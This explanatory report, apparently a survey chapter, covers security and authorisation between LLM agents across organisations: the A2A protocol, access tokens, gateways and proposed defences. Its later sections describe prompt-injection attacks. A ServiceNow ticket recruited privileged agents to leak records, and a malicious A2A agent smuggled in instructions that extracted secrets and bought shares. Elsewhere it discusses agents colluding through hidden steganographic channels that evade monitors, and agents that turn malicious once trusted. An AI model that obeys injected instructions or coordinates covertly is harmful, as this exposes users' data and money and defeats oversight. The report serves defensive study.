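Leaks can also build up along a chain of agents when nobody is trying to extract private data. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) models a request that passes through several agents in turn. No agent sends its private data or reads another's, but each agent's output depends statistically on its private data. Later agents reuse that output, so the leakage accumulates.

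### Testing the proposed remedies

Ko and colleagues suggest a countermeasure for each challenge they identify. Under Anderson's conditions, an enforcement mechanism must resist tampering, check every request and be small enough to analyse. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add practical questions, including what a defence can observe, when it can intervene and whom it must trust.

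To vet new teams, each agent would keep a learned trust score for every other agent, based on the consistency of that agent's messages, its errors and its rule violations. Agents with low scores would go into quarantine, and those with high scores would gain priority or temporary leadership. Such a score estimates future conduct from past conduct. The insurer's claims agent may have arranged hundreds of rides without a fault, so its score would be excellent when it forwards the van operator's demand for a discharge summary, and would fall only afterwards. A patient attacker could also behave well until the other agents put it in charge.

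The session-level semantic firewall, meant to stop leaks like the payroll one, is closer to enforcement because it can block a message. A language model reads the dialogue through a sliding window, keeps a graph of the people and figures mentioned, and redacts any answer that would breach policy when combined with earlier ones. But the decision is still a model's judgement, which nobody can analyse as Anderson required. A contractor may also evade the firewall by waiting until the earlier answer has left the window before asking the next question. The firewall also keeps learning from transcripts that other organisations share, which exposes it to the same kind of poisoning as the content-moderation systems in the table.

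Each organisation would run its own firewall. Ko and colleagues concede that information can still leak when each response complies with policy but the responses reveal too much together. They recommend conservative policies that account for what outsiders might combine. The payroll example is such a leak if the payroll and HR agents are behind different firewalls. A conservative policy would forbid the HR agent to name the top earner, and a fixed rule can do that without the firewall.

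To make information traceable, agents would learn to favour certain words so that a decoder could later identify which agent wrote which part of a text. This helps an investigator after the harm is done. A malicious agent can omit its mark, and later agents may erase other agents' marks by rephrasing the text. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that a sound record of where data came from does not establish that the data were true.

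Hidden marks also conflict with one defence against collusion, paraphrasing every message to destroy secret signals, because paraphrasing could destroy the marks too. In an experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report, paraphrasing also reduced the number of fully successful game-programming runs from 15 out of 50 to three or four, and some hidden channels survived.

Other proposals need a party that both sides trust. In one, each organisation would run a supervising model that negotiates with its counterpart when goals conflict. In another, a shared critic model would observe every agent's contribution and adjust its rewards when agents' objectives drift. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that both schemes use a trusted arbitration system between domains, which they distinguish from a hierarchical authority, but they start from the premise that organisations cannot assume universal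 trust or governance. Somebody would have to run the critic, and rival firms would have to let it watch their agents. The proposed remedy for collusion, which trains agents against simulated conspirators until conspiring no longer benefits them, likewise needs someone who can train other people's agents. The most enforceable part of the arbitration scheme is the option of having human operators on both sides approve an instruction before it takes effect.

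Proofs over encrypted data come closest to what a guard needs. In the prescription example, the agents would return an encrypted answer with a proof that others could check without seeing the patient's scans. If the proof is purely cryptographic, a fixed program can verify it, and the pharmacy can refuse any prescription that lacks one. Ko and colleagues also suggest using a language model as the verifier, but an attacker could fool the model's judgement. They describe current protocols as "too slow for real-time use" and hope that combining them with faster two-party computation will help. Even a fast proof would show only that the prescription came unaltered from the agreed process, not that the pharmacy was entitled to see it.

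### Why a high score does not stop a violation

Ko and colleagues also propose three metrics for each challenge, such as the share of messages between organisations that carry a valid signature. An operator could display these on a dashboard and "halt execution if some metric drops below 0.9".

Suppose the hospital and the insurer exchange 10,000 messages a day, of which 9,990 carry valid signatures. The score is 0.999, but the ten unsigned messages have still gone through, and one of them may have contained a patient's psychiatric notes. With a threshold of 0.9, a thousand unsigned messages a day could go through without triggering a halt. A halt would also stop the thousands of signed messages that patients' rides depend on.

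It would be simpler to refuse each unsigned message as it arrives. Every accepted message should then have a signature, so if the proportion of signed messages is below 1, some route avoids the check. The gateway between the organisations does the counting, so the metric misses anything the agents exchange outside it. If the records agent pastes a chart into a shared calendar, for example, neither the number of signed messages nor the total changes.

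A valid signature also doesn't show that the sender is allowed to have what it requests. Agent2Agent, a protocol already in use between agents, largely leaves that check to developers. Every message in the payroll example could carry a valid signature and so receive a perfect score.

Scores are also difficult to compare. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that 13 calculated an "attack success rate", but with different units and definitions of success. A rate of 60% in one evaluation may therefore measure a different event from 60% in another. Ko and colleagues hope that regulators will use their ratios as a scorecard for certification, but regulators would first have to decide what counts as an attack.

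### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security among agents is "non-compositional", meaning that agents can form an unsafe system even if each one is safe on its own and passes every test. The payroll and HR agents are a clear example, since both obey their rules.

A 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, measured a similar effect. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards broken complied with them but was less capable. Each model alone generated vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. An attacker who gave the difficult, innocent-looking parts to Claude and the rest to Llama succeeded 43% of the time. This is a less clear case than the payroll one, since Llama was safe only because it was incapable, but the comparison with each model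 alone shows that the combination mattered.

Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also succeed against a single agent, but only six of the evaluations tested a single agent for comparison. The other 15 don't show whether having several agents made the attack worse.

The cascade problem between classified networks is an older example. Some rules do hold for a whole system. For example, the rule against writing data to a lower security level holds for any chain of programs. But somebody has to assign the labels, and in the payroll example that person would have had to label the two answers together as more secret than either one alone.

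Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also make the stronger claim that some coordination is undetectable even to an observer who reads every message. Agents that share a secret key can hide messages in ordinary text without changing its statistical properties, so a better monitor would not help. The paper concludes that high-stakes systems may also need limits on permissions, resources and shared state that bound the damage even when nobody identifies the attacker, though it leaves the formal treatment to later work. For example, if the insurer capped the price of a ride at $200, a claims agent secretly working with the booking agent could waste at most $200 on each ride. Leaks of secrets are harder to limit, because one short answer may reveal a whole secret.

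### A reply on the authors' behalf

Ko and colleagues could fairly object that they never claimed to meet this standard. They call their paper a Perspective and their countermeasures "possible directions", and they point out which leaks the firewalls would miss and how slow the proofs are. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise present preliminary work and a research agenda. An agenda is useful if it gets people working on the right problems early. The early internet's designers put connectivity ahead of security, and engineers spent decades adding defences afterwards.

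Some of the problems also have no exact rule to enforce. No fixed program can decide in general whether two English sentences together reveal somebody's salary, so a learned firewall that catches most such cases is better than none. A company could use one fairly safely by letting it block answers that the fixed rules allow but never release answers that they forbid, so that its mistakes cause only refusals.

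The objection is weaker for the metrics, because a certificate based on them would encourage a hospital to rely on them now. It is also largely unknown how well any of the proposals would work between real organisations. In 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, group membership was fixed from the start, and in the other two a single administrator ran all the agents. These evaluations therefore provide little evidence on how an organisation's agents should admit a stranger or stop trusting a partner.

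## The Agent2Agent protocol

Before two organisations can enforce rules between their agents, the agents need a common way to exchange requests. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely supported standard that defines how one agent finds another, sends it work and collects the result. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes version 1.0, released in March 2026, as the first stable version. A minor update, 1.0.1, followed in May. In August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced that the project was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

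The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

### From agent card to result

In the hospital example, the records agent is the client and the insurer's claims agent is the server. The records agent first fetches the claims agent's agent card, a structured text file that every A2A server has to make available, usually at a standard location on its web domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets clients find cards through a registry or use an address that their own engineers have configured. A hospital that already has a contract with the insurer would sensibly choose the configured address, because its agent then never has to pick from a list of unfamiliar insurers.

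The card gives the agent's name, provider, network addresses and skills. One of the insurer's skills might be "check transport cover". The insurer can reserve a fuller card, with more skills, for authenticated callers.

The card also declares how callers must authenticate. The options include API keys, the web authorisation standard OAuth 2.0, and mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates. The card does not supply a credential, so the hospital has to obtain one outside the protocol, typically by having an administrator register the records agent with the insurer. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source agent identity project that began at Cisco, points out that somebody has to do this for each agent with each partner. A hospital with five agents and twelve insurers would need sixty registrations, each with a secret to manage.

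The records agent can now send a message, which may contain text, files or structured data. For example, it might write, "Please arrange a wheelchair-accessible ride home on Friday at three." The claims agent either answers at once or opens a task and gives it an identifier. If it needs to know whether a relative will travel too, it pauses the task to ask for input, and the records agent replies using the same identifier. This back-and-forth also makes session smuggling possible, where a remote agent slips extra instructions into a conversation. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The claims agent returns the result as an artifact, such as a short document with the pick-up time, the vehicle and the price.

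Meanwhile the claims agent has opened a separate task with the booking agent, using its own credentials. The hospital cannot see that task. A2A's designers intended this. The protocol lets agents work together without access to each other's memory, plans or tools, which suits companies that do not want to expose them.

It also has a drawback, which engineers at the cloud data company Eon found when they moved three specialist agents out of their assistant and connected them through A2A. Their account, the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it, though they would choose A2A again. In the hospital's case, the insurer cannot tell from the protocol whether a nurse or a billing clerk made the request, and the hospital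 cannot tell that the pick-up time came from a van operator's web page.

### What a compliant agent has to do

| | Required | Recommended | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The server makes one available | Clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card | Whether to sign the card |
| Connection | Encryption in production | Clients check the server's certificate | Which of the supported transports to use |
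| Credentials | The server checks them on every request | Owners replace them periodically | How the client obtains them |
| Access to tasks | The server checks authorisation on every operation | The developer documents the access rules | The access rules themselves |
| Pause for authorisation | The agent explains what it needs, unless the parties have already agreed the details | The credential travels directly to the agent over a secure channel | What the credential permits |

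Before signing a card, the signer puts its contents into a standard form by leaving out the signature and certain default values, then arranging the remaining fields in a fixed order without extra spaces. This ensures that the hospital and the insurer compute over the same bytes. If an attacker changes the network address in a signed card, verification fails. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion", but signing is optional.

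A valid signature also does not prove that the insurer signed the card unless the hospital knows that the key is the insurer's. The signature's header can include the web address of the public key, so an impostor could sign a fake card for the insurer with its own key and put that key's address in the header. The listed verification steps would succeed, because none of them checks that the key belongs to the insurer. The hospital can prevent this by keeping its own store of partners' keys, which the A2A Protocol specification permits but does not require.

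The rule on access to tasks is stricter. A server must check authorisation on every operation, and before any database query that could reveal whether somebody else's task exists. For requests that arrive through A2A, this comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. However, each agent's developer defines the access rules that the check enforces. If an insurer's rule let any authenticated hospital read every other hospital's tasks, the insurer's agent would arguably still comply with the protocol.

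Developers also have to write the authorisation check or find somewhere to plug it in. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026) reported in June, three months after the specification reached 1.0, that version 1.1.0 of the Java software kit for A2A had added the kit's first standard hook for per-user task authorisation.

### A task that pauses for permission

Sometimes an agent discovers partway through a task that it lacks the authority to finish. Suppose the van operator will not assign a driver without seeing the patient's mobility assessment, a chart page the hospital does not normally release. The booking agent moves its task into the `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` state and attaches a message explaining what it needs. The claims agent cannot release a hospital document, so it moves its own task into the same state. The records agent receives that update and asks the nurse.

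This is a sensible way to get a decision to somebody who can make it, but it also gives prompt injection a convenient route. The van operator's hidden demand for a discharge summary could now reach a nurse as a polite request in the insurer's name.

Suppose the request is honest and the nurse agrees. The hospital issues an access token that lets the booking agent fetch the assessment from the hospital's server. The token might give access to only the assessment or to the whole chart. It might expire after ten minutes or stay valid until someone cancels it. The booking agent might use it again when the operator changes drivers, or pass it to the operator.

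Version 1.0 of A2A contains no rule on this, and a later working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, states explicitly that the protocol does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of whatever the agent gets back. The draft leaves these to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the pause itself as authorisation for anything. It also must not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the developer, issuer or extension provides for it.

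Delivering the token is also awkward. The specification recommends sending it directly to the agent that asked for it, but the hospital has no contract with the booking service and may have no secure way to reach it. The two sides can agree to pass the token back along the chain instead, but then the claims agent handles it as well. In that case, the specification recommends tying the token to the booking agent, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting any sensitive contents. To do either, the hospital needs to be sure which key belongs to the booking agent, and it would probably have to rely on the insurer to tell it.

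If the nurse has second thoughts, the client can ask to cancel the task, but the server doesn't guarantee success, and cancelling the task does not withdraw the token. The specification recommends that agents have a way to revoke credentials but does not define one. The booking agent may also resume work as soon as the token arrives, without waiting for a further message, so the assessment could be sent before the records agent learns that the task has restarted.

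### Should the protocol define permissions?

There is a good case for leaving permissions out of A2A. The specification treats agents as "standard enterprise applications" and relies on the security systems that companies already run. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* makes authorisation depend on the particular agent, the data it handles and the company's policies. The hospital already has software that controls who may open a chart, staff who maintain it and auditors who examine it. If A2A had its own language for permissions, the hospital would have to keep two sets of rules, which would eventually conflict. A standards committee also could not list every permission that hospitals, insurers and van operators might need.

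A thin protocol is also easier to adopt, which probably helped A2A gain 150 supporters in its first year. The web is a precedent for thin protocols. A server can refuse a request by returning the status code 403, which every browser treats as a refusal, even though each website has its own rules about who may see what.

The precedent applies only in part, because a browser only needs to understand that the server refused, whereas everyone who issues, holds or honours a permission must understand it the same way. Suppose the hospital sends the mobility assessment to the insurer with permission to share it "for transport", by which it means with the van operator. The insurer's systems use "transport" for everyone involved in arranging rides, including a contractor that analyses prices, so the contractor gets a copy. Both agents have fully complied with the A2A specification. The hospital's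 access system can't prevent the sharing, because the assessment is already in the insurer's domain.

Organisations can settle such meanings by contract, pair by pair. Twenty organisations that all dealt with one another would need 190 agreements.

The argument for restraint is sound for the rules themselves, because the hospital should decide who reads its charts, but it is weaker against a common format. A standard permission could have fields for the holder, action, document and expiry time, which each organisation would fill in. A2A already takes this approach to authentication, where the card lists the accepted schemes in a common format and the insurer chooses among them. A common format for permissions would not have settled what "transport" means, but it would have given the hospital a place to name the van operator as the only permitted recipient.

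### Task-based access control

AGNTCY is working on such a format, under the name task-based access control. In the part of its system that already runs, an administrator writes rules that allow a named tool, such as `gmail_find_email`, deny it or require approval. Software evaluates the rule each time the agent calls the tool, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for an old token to expire. If the rule requires approval, the software halts the call and notifies a person's registered device, showing which agent is calling, what it is calling and the requested tool.

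The rule is actually enforced, but despite its name, it applies to the agent rather than to a task. If the hospital allowed its records agent to use a tool called `read_mobility_assessment`, the rule would allow the call for any patient and any purpose. AGNTCY calls this standing authority and distinguishes it from task-bound authority, which it has designed only in outline.

A task-bound permission for the ride would identify the nurse, the agents acting for the nurse, and the task. It would name one action, reading, and one document, the assessment. It would expire soon and work only for an agent that could prove it held a particular cryptographic key. If the booking agent asked for the discharge summary, the hospital's server could refuse simply because the document's name did not match the one in the permission. AGNTCY's service does not yet issue permissions like this, and a working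 group is still specifying them.

Even the finished version would not enforce the nurse's purpose, because "Get the patient home safely" is ordinary prose and no server can test a request against it. AGNTCY treats the objective as context for the person who decides, and limits enforcement to the action, the resource and the task.

A2A messages also have no field for the skill that the caller wants to use. The insurer's card may list "check transport cover" as a skill with its own security requirements, but the records agent sends its request as a sentence, which the claims agent has to interpret. A policy program at the boundary therefore has no skill name to look up. In AGNTCY's worked example, where one agent passes an infrastructure problem to another, the exchange between the two agents "enforces nothing", and every check takes place later, when the second agent calls a tool.

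The proposed remedy is an extension in which the caller declares its intended skill, actions and resources. The declaration may only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise an agent could give itself authority by declaring it. A fixed program could compare the declaration with the insurer's rules before work starts.

It would have more difficulty checking that the declaration matched the request. The records agent might declare "check transport cover" and then ask in the text for another patient's claims history. AGNTCY expects the receiving agent to compare the declaration with the task it infers from the message, but if it uses a language model to do this, a cleverly worded message can cause the model to infer the wrong task. The later tool call can be checked more reliably, because a program can read its name and arguments.

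The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has this advantage from the start, since an agent's request to an MCP server names the tool. MCP is also more specific about how a client proves its identity. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) lists tighter authorisation among the main changes in the July 2026 revision. According to AGNTCY, the revision recommends that a client with no prior registration use a web address as its identifier. The authorisation server fetches the client's details and public keys from that address, so nobody has to register the client or share a secret with it beforehand. The same method could spare the hospital most of its sixty registrations. It identifies the client but does not determine what the client may do. Neither MCP nor A2A specifies what should happen when an agent needs authority it does not have.

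### Credentials, gateways and an expired draft

Other proposals focus on the evidence an agent can present. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) suggests answering authorisation requests with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from third parties such as regulators. In May 2026 the A2A community opened an experimental repository for the idea, the A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026). A van operator might use such a credential to prove it holds a licence to carry patients. The hospital would still need to decide whether licensed operators should see mobility assessments.

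*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) sets out a more complete design. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. King, Ramdhany and Liu work at Lancaster University, the BBC and Huawei. The design places a gateway at the edge of each organisation, and all traffic between the agents passes through both gateways.

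In the ride example, the records agent would give its gateway a token and a description of the action it was requesting. The gateway would check the hospital's policy and obtain a new token that the insurer's domain accepts, a step called token exchange. The request would carry the new token and a record of the call chain. That record identifies the person who made the original request and every agent in between, and it limits how much further the authority may pass and for what purpose. The insurer could see that a nurse was asking, information that Eon's engineers found missing. The hospital could also refuse the booking agent's request for a chart because it had come through two other agents.

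King and colleagues set stricter rules for tokens than A2A does. A token must state its scope and expiry time, and should last for minutes or hours. Nobody may reuse it for an unrelated operation unless policy explicitly permits this, and there must be a way to revoke it or check its status.

These gateways resemble the guards between military networks, but they rely more on checking credentials and less on inspecting content. The headquarters' sentence about May, which revealed that the refuelling ship was out of action, would pass through both gateways if it came with the right token.

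The draft also does not solve the problem with "transport". It requires every token to have a scope but does not standardise the language in which organisations write policies, so two organisations could implement everything it describes and still interpret the same scope differently. It leaves each deployment to decide how to represent call chains, with more detail promised in a later version.

The draft also has modest standing. It is classed as informational, and the March version expired on 16 September 2026 because Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless updated. Newer drafts compete with it. One of them, AAP, which the IETF (2026) posted in July, is meant to complement A2A and MCP by handling authorisation. It provides short-lived grants of specific powers and sets a time limit for notifying other organisations of a revocation. Like any individual draft, AAP is a non-binding proposal.

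Companies can already buy products that put a policy in front of an agent. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a gateway policy that checks A2A requests for an additional access token. If the token is missing, the gateway itself replies that the task needs authorisation, and keeps the task's identifier so the client can continue later. The hospital could protect the mobility assessment in the same way, provided every route to the document ran through the gateway. Once the booking agent had a valid token, however, the gateway could not distinguish fetching the assessment for Friday's ride from fetching it for the van operator's marketing list.

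## Two attacks that passed through authenticated agents

In late 2025, security researchers published two demonstrations in which agents with valid credentials took harmful actions for an unauthorised person. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, attacked the Now Assist agents of ServiceNow, whose platform large organisations use to handle IT tickets and other internal requests. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, attacked an agent that used A2A to work with an outside agent.

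### A support ticket that recruits an agent

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, set up two Now Assist agents that only an administrator could use. The first, a categorisation agent, read and summarised support tickets. The second, a record management agent, could read, create and update records, including tickets. Costello also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's.

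The ordinary user filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent that read it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary. Nothing happened until the administrator asked the categorisation agent to deal with the new ticket. The platform's orchestrator, which finds a suitable agent for each piece of work, then brought in the record management agent. That agent opened the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

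AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores text in a field and waits for a more privileged user's agent to read it. This exposes any agent that reads fields filled in by people other than its own user, including most agents that work on tickets.

By default, Now Assist agents ran with the permissions of whoever started the interaction. The administrator had started this one, so the agents could open any ticket the administrator could, regardless of who had written the instructions. In other tests, Costello got an agent to grant a user the administrator role and email the contents of records to an outsider.

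Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

- Both of the language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find each other.
- Agents published to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant, automatically joined the same team.
- Publishing an agent also made it discoverable to the rest of its team.

An administrator who published two agents for unrelated jobs had therefore connected them, often without realising it. The attack also needed tools that ran without human approval. ServiceNow offers a supervised mode, in which a user must approve each action before it runs.

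ServiceNow told Costello that it intended these behaviours, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that the AI had no bug, telling The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". The design is defensible because agents that find each other save customers from building every workflow by hand, and an agent with fewer permissions than its user will sometimes fail at the user's task. But these defaults also act as a security policy, which many customers did not know they had adopted.

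### What ServiceNow changed

Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes role masking, which the December 2025 release introduced as a required part of setting up an agent. A role is a named bundle of permissions. An administrator lists the roles that an agent may use, and the agent runs only with those that its user also holds. If a larger workflow calls the agent, the roles must be on the workflow's list as well. A categorisation agent with a short list can therefore no longer act as a full administrator, even if an administrator starts it.

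The protection has gaps. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, updated in March 2026, warns that agents inherit all of their user's roles unless a system property is set to true. Masking also does not apply to agents that run under their own fixed account, a setup customers may choose because the account has more permissions than the user. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes*, a later patch denied access to agents and their tools by default, but only on newly activated customer systems.

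ServiceNow removed the record management agent after Costello reported a separate flaw in October 2025. By August 2026, ServiceNow's documentation page *Record management AI agent* again listed an agent of that name. The agent now shows the user a record and makes changes only if the user approves, and its data access is limited to two named roles. One of them, `itil`, is ServiceNow's standard role for staff who work on tickets. The limit should prevent the agent from making anyone an administrator, but it probably still leaves enough access to copy one ticket into another. The main protection against such copying is the user's approval.

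ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes the order in which the platform checks a request, from workflow to agent to tool. Every check concerns roles, not who wrote the instruction the agent is following.

### Instructions added during a conversation

Unit 42's attack targeted a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. The assistant delegated news questions to a malicious research assistant, a separate agent reached through A2A.

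The user asked for their portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant passed the briefing request to the research assistant, which used A2A's pause for further input to send its own messages. It delivered the briefing only after the financial assistant had responded to them. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling because the remote agent hides its instructions between a legitimate request and the expected answer.

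In one demonstration, the research assistant asked what looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its standing instructions, its tools and the format for calling them, and its earlier conversation with the user. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request for news and the briefing. In the other, the smuggled instructions led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attacker had to know about the purchase tool beforehand, but the questions in the first demonstration would have revealed it.

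Unit 42 could watch all this in a developer's interface. Someone using an ordinary chat application would probably have seen only the news briefing.

A stateful exchange, in which later messages depend on earlier ones, is harder to judge than a single request. An order to buy shares is obviously out of place as the reply to a question about news. But suppose the research assistant asks which industries the briefing should cover, then which companies in those industries the client owns, then how large each holding is so that it can put the most important news first. Each question follows sensibly from the last answer, and after three of them an outside party has the client's portfolio. A checker would have to keep track of the whole conversation and decide when it stopped being about news. Harmless answers also added up in the payroll example, but here the questioner is a language model too,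 and it can change its approach whenever the victim doesn't answer.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and expects the technique to work with any protocol that keeps conversation history. It considers MCP less exposed because MCP servers generally handle each call separately and run fixed code. Injected instructions can still travel through both protocols. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) describes chains built by security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin, in which an instruction enters one component and passes to others as an ordinary work request. The recipients may check it less strictly than outside input because it comes from a trusted component.

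### The missing check on origin

Authentication worked in the ServiceNow case. The administrator and the ordinary user were both who they appeared to be, and the platform would have blocked the ordinary user from opening the restricted ticket directly. In Unit 42's case, the financial assistant had connected to the intended agent, so verifying that agent's identity would not have stopped the attack.

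An ordinary access check takes three inputs: the requester, the action, and the object. It would allow the administrator to read the restricted ticket. A check on origin would add a fourth input, the author of the text that prompted the request. Under the rule David C relayed, an agent that has read the ordinary user's ticket should have no more privileges than that user. The record management agent's request would then fail, because the ordinary user may not read the restricted ticket.

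Like Biba's low-water mark policy, though, the rule can block legitimate work. If the administrator asked for a summary of twenty tickets from twenty people, none of whom can read the others' tickets, the agent would lose permission to open the second after reading the first. The platform could make an exception for tickets the administrator had asked for, but it would then need a reliable record of which requests came from the administrator and which came from a ticket, and the model can't supply that record.

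In August 2026, *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026) reported a similar weakness that Pillar Security had found in a public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent read submissions from strangers, and a more powerful agent took commands only from project members. The public-facing agent posted its comments with a member's access token, so an injected instruction could make it post a command that the powerful agent would accept. Giving the public-facing agent a separate account would have been an easy partial fix, and according to Pillar Security it could have prevented most of the attack. The powerful agent still would not have identified who wrote the instruction, but it would have detected that no project member had sent the command.

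Agents that share an owner are also at risk. The Now Assist agents all ran on one platform, and the hostile text came from one of the platform's own users. Unit 42 considers the risk of session smuggling lower when one administrator controls all the agents, which seems right when the attacker is a malicious outside agent.

### Which remedies would have stopped which attack

AppOmni and Unit 42 both suggest remedies, which differ a good deal in what they would have prevented.

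| Remedy | Restricted ticket copied | Private details disclosed | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent teams | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Approval outside the conversation | Stopped if the administrator notices the copying | Not stopped, unless the user approves every message | Stopped if the user refuses |
| Signed agent cards | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
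| Checks that the conversation stays on task | Possibly stopped | Unreliable | Probably stopped |

AppOmni advises customers to divide agents into teams that each contain only the agents a particular task needs. This is a fixed rule, like restricting an agent's tools, because the orchestrator cannot recruit an agent from outside the team. AppOmni concedes that a misled agent could still do anything its own team can do. Teams would not have protected the agent Unit 42 attacked, which already had the purchase tool and didn't need another agent's help. But its designers could have applied the same idea and stopped both demonstrations by sending news requests through an agent that had neither the portfolio nor the purchase tool.

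Human approval works best against the share purchase, because a user who asked for news has good reason to refuse a prompt to buy ten shares. Unit 42 wants the prompt to appear in a fixed part of the application or as a push notification, where the model can't influence it. The separate Now Assist flaw that Costello reported in October 2025 shows why. Authentication did fail in that case, and an outsider could impersonate a user. AppOmni explains that the agent asked for confirmation before acting, but in the same conversation, so the impostor could give it.

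Approval is less reliable for the ticket because a request to update one looks routine, and the administrator would need to see the new text and recognise its source. In the disclosure demonstration, the secrets were disclosed in ordinary messages between the agents, and asking the user to approve every message would largely defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

Signed agent cards help against impersonation, such as a fake research assistant set up under a trusted firm's name, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they do not prevent an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, also describes agents that behave well until a partner has integrated them and then turn malicious. Such an agent can keep a valid card. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* groups impersonation and the subversion of trusted agents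 under one heading and recommends authenticating every handoff between agents. Unit 42's research assistant would have passed that authentication, since it never pretended to be another agent.

Unit 42 proposes that the client agent store the user's original request, compare the meaning of every later instruction with it, and end the session if the conversation departs too far. This check would probably have caught the share purchase, because buying shares is very different from summarising news. It might miss the questions about the client's holdings, which are more similar to the original task, and an attacker can change the subject gradually. The comparison also depends on a model's judgement of language, so it has the same weaknesses as other models used as guards.

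AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agents used, which is easier to automate. Summarising a ticket, for example, should not require any tool that changes records. AppOmni proposes this comparison mainly for monitoring, but if the software makes it before a tool runs, it can block the call.

### Demonstrations and observed abuse

Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling used in a real attack when it published its account in October 2025. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classifies AppOmni's finding as risk research rather than an incident. Neither company gives a success rate, so their demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. Newer models would probably resist more of the injected text.

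Both companies also sell protection against such attacks. AppOmni (2025) announced a product for monitoring ServiceNow's agents on 19 November 2025 and promotes it in its account of the attack. These commercial interests are a reason for caution about how common or urgent the problem is. There is less reason to doubt that the ticket attack worked, since ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour behind it.

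*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools that use the same general method, attacking AI agents through the content the agents read. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence of safety, because these attacks leave few obvious traces. After the ticket attack, the records would show an administrator's agents reading one ticket and updating another, both of which they had permission to do.

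## Access tokens that carry delegated authority across organisations

An agent that calls another organisation's agent needs a credential, but A2A does not specify what that credential permits. A common choice is an access token under OAuth 2.0, a web standard that lets, for example, a printing service fetch someone's photographs without their password. An authorisation server issues the token, and the service that receives it uses its contents to decide whether to carry out the request.

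### Acting as the nurse or for the nurse

The quickest way to connect the hospital's records agent to other services is to give it the nurse's own token, but those services then cannot distinguish the agent from the nurse. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) points out that if a web page manipulates an agent using an employee's token into exporting a customer list at two in the morning, the logs show an employee making an ordinary export. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, reports that sharing credentials with agents has quickly become common. It considers this a particular problem in finance and health care, where organisations may have to prove who did what. If a chart leaves the hospital under the nurse's name, the nurse can blame the agent, and the hospital has no record that shows which of them sent it.

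RFC 8693, which the IETF published in January 2020, defines token exchange, in which a program gives an authorisation server one token and gets back another for a particular use. The standard distinguishes two ways an agent can act for someone, such as a nurse. Under impersonation, the agent has the nurse's rights and nobody can tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the nurse's representative. A delegation token records the person represented in a field called `sub`, for subject, and the agent in `act`, for actor.

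Suppose the nurse asks on Thursday afternoon for Friday's ride. The token that the records agent presents to the insurer's claims agent could look like this, in simplified form:

```
{
  "iss":   "insurer-authorisation-server",
  "sub":   "nurse-4471",
  "act":   { "sub": "records-agent" },
  "aud":   "claims-agent",
  "scope": "cover:check ride:request",
  "exp":   "Thursday 14:10"
}
```

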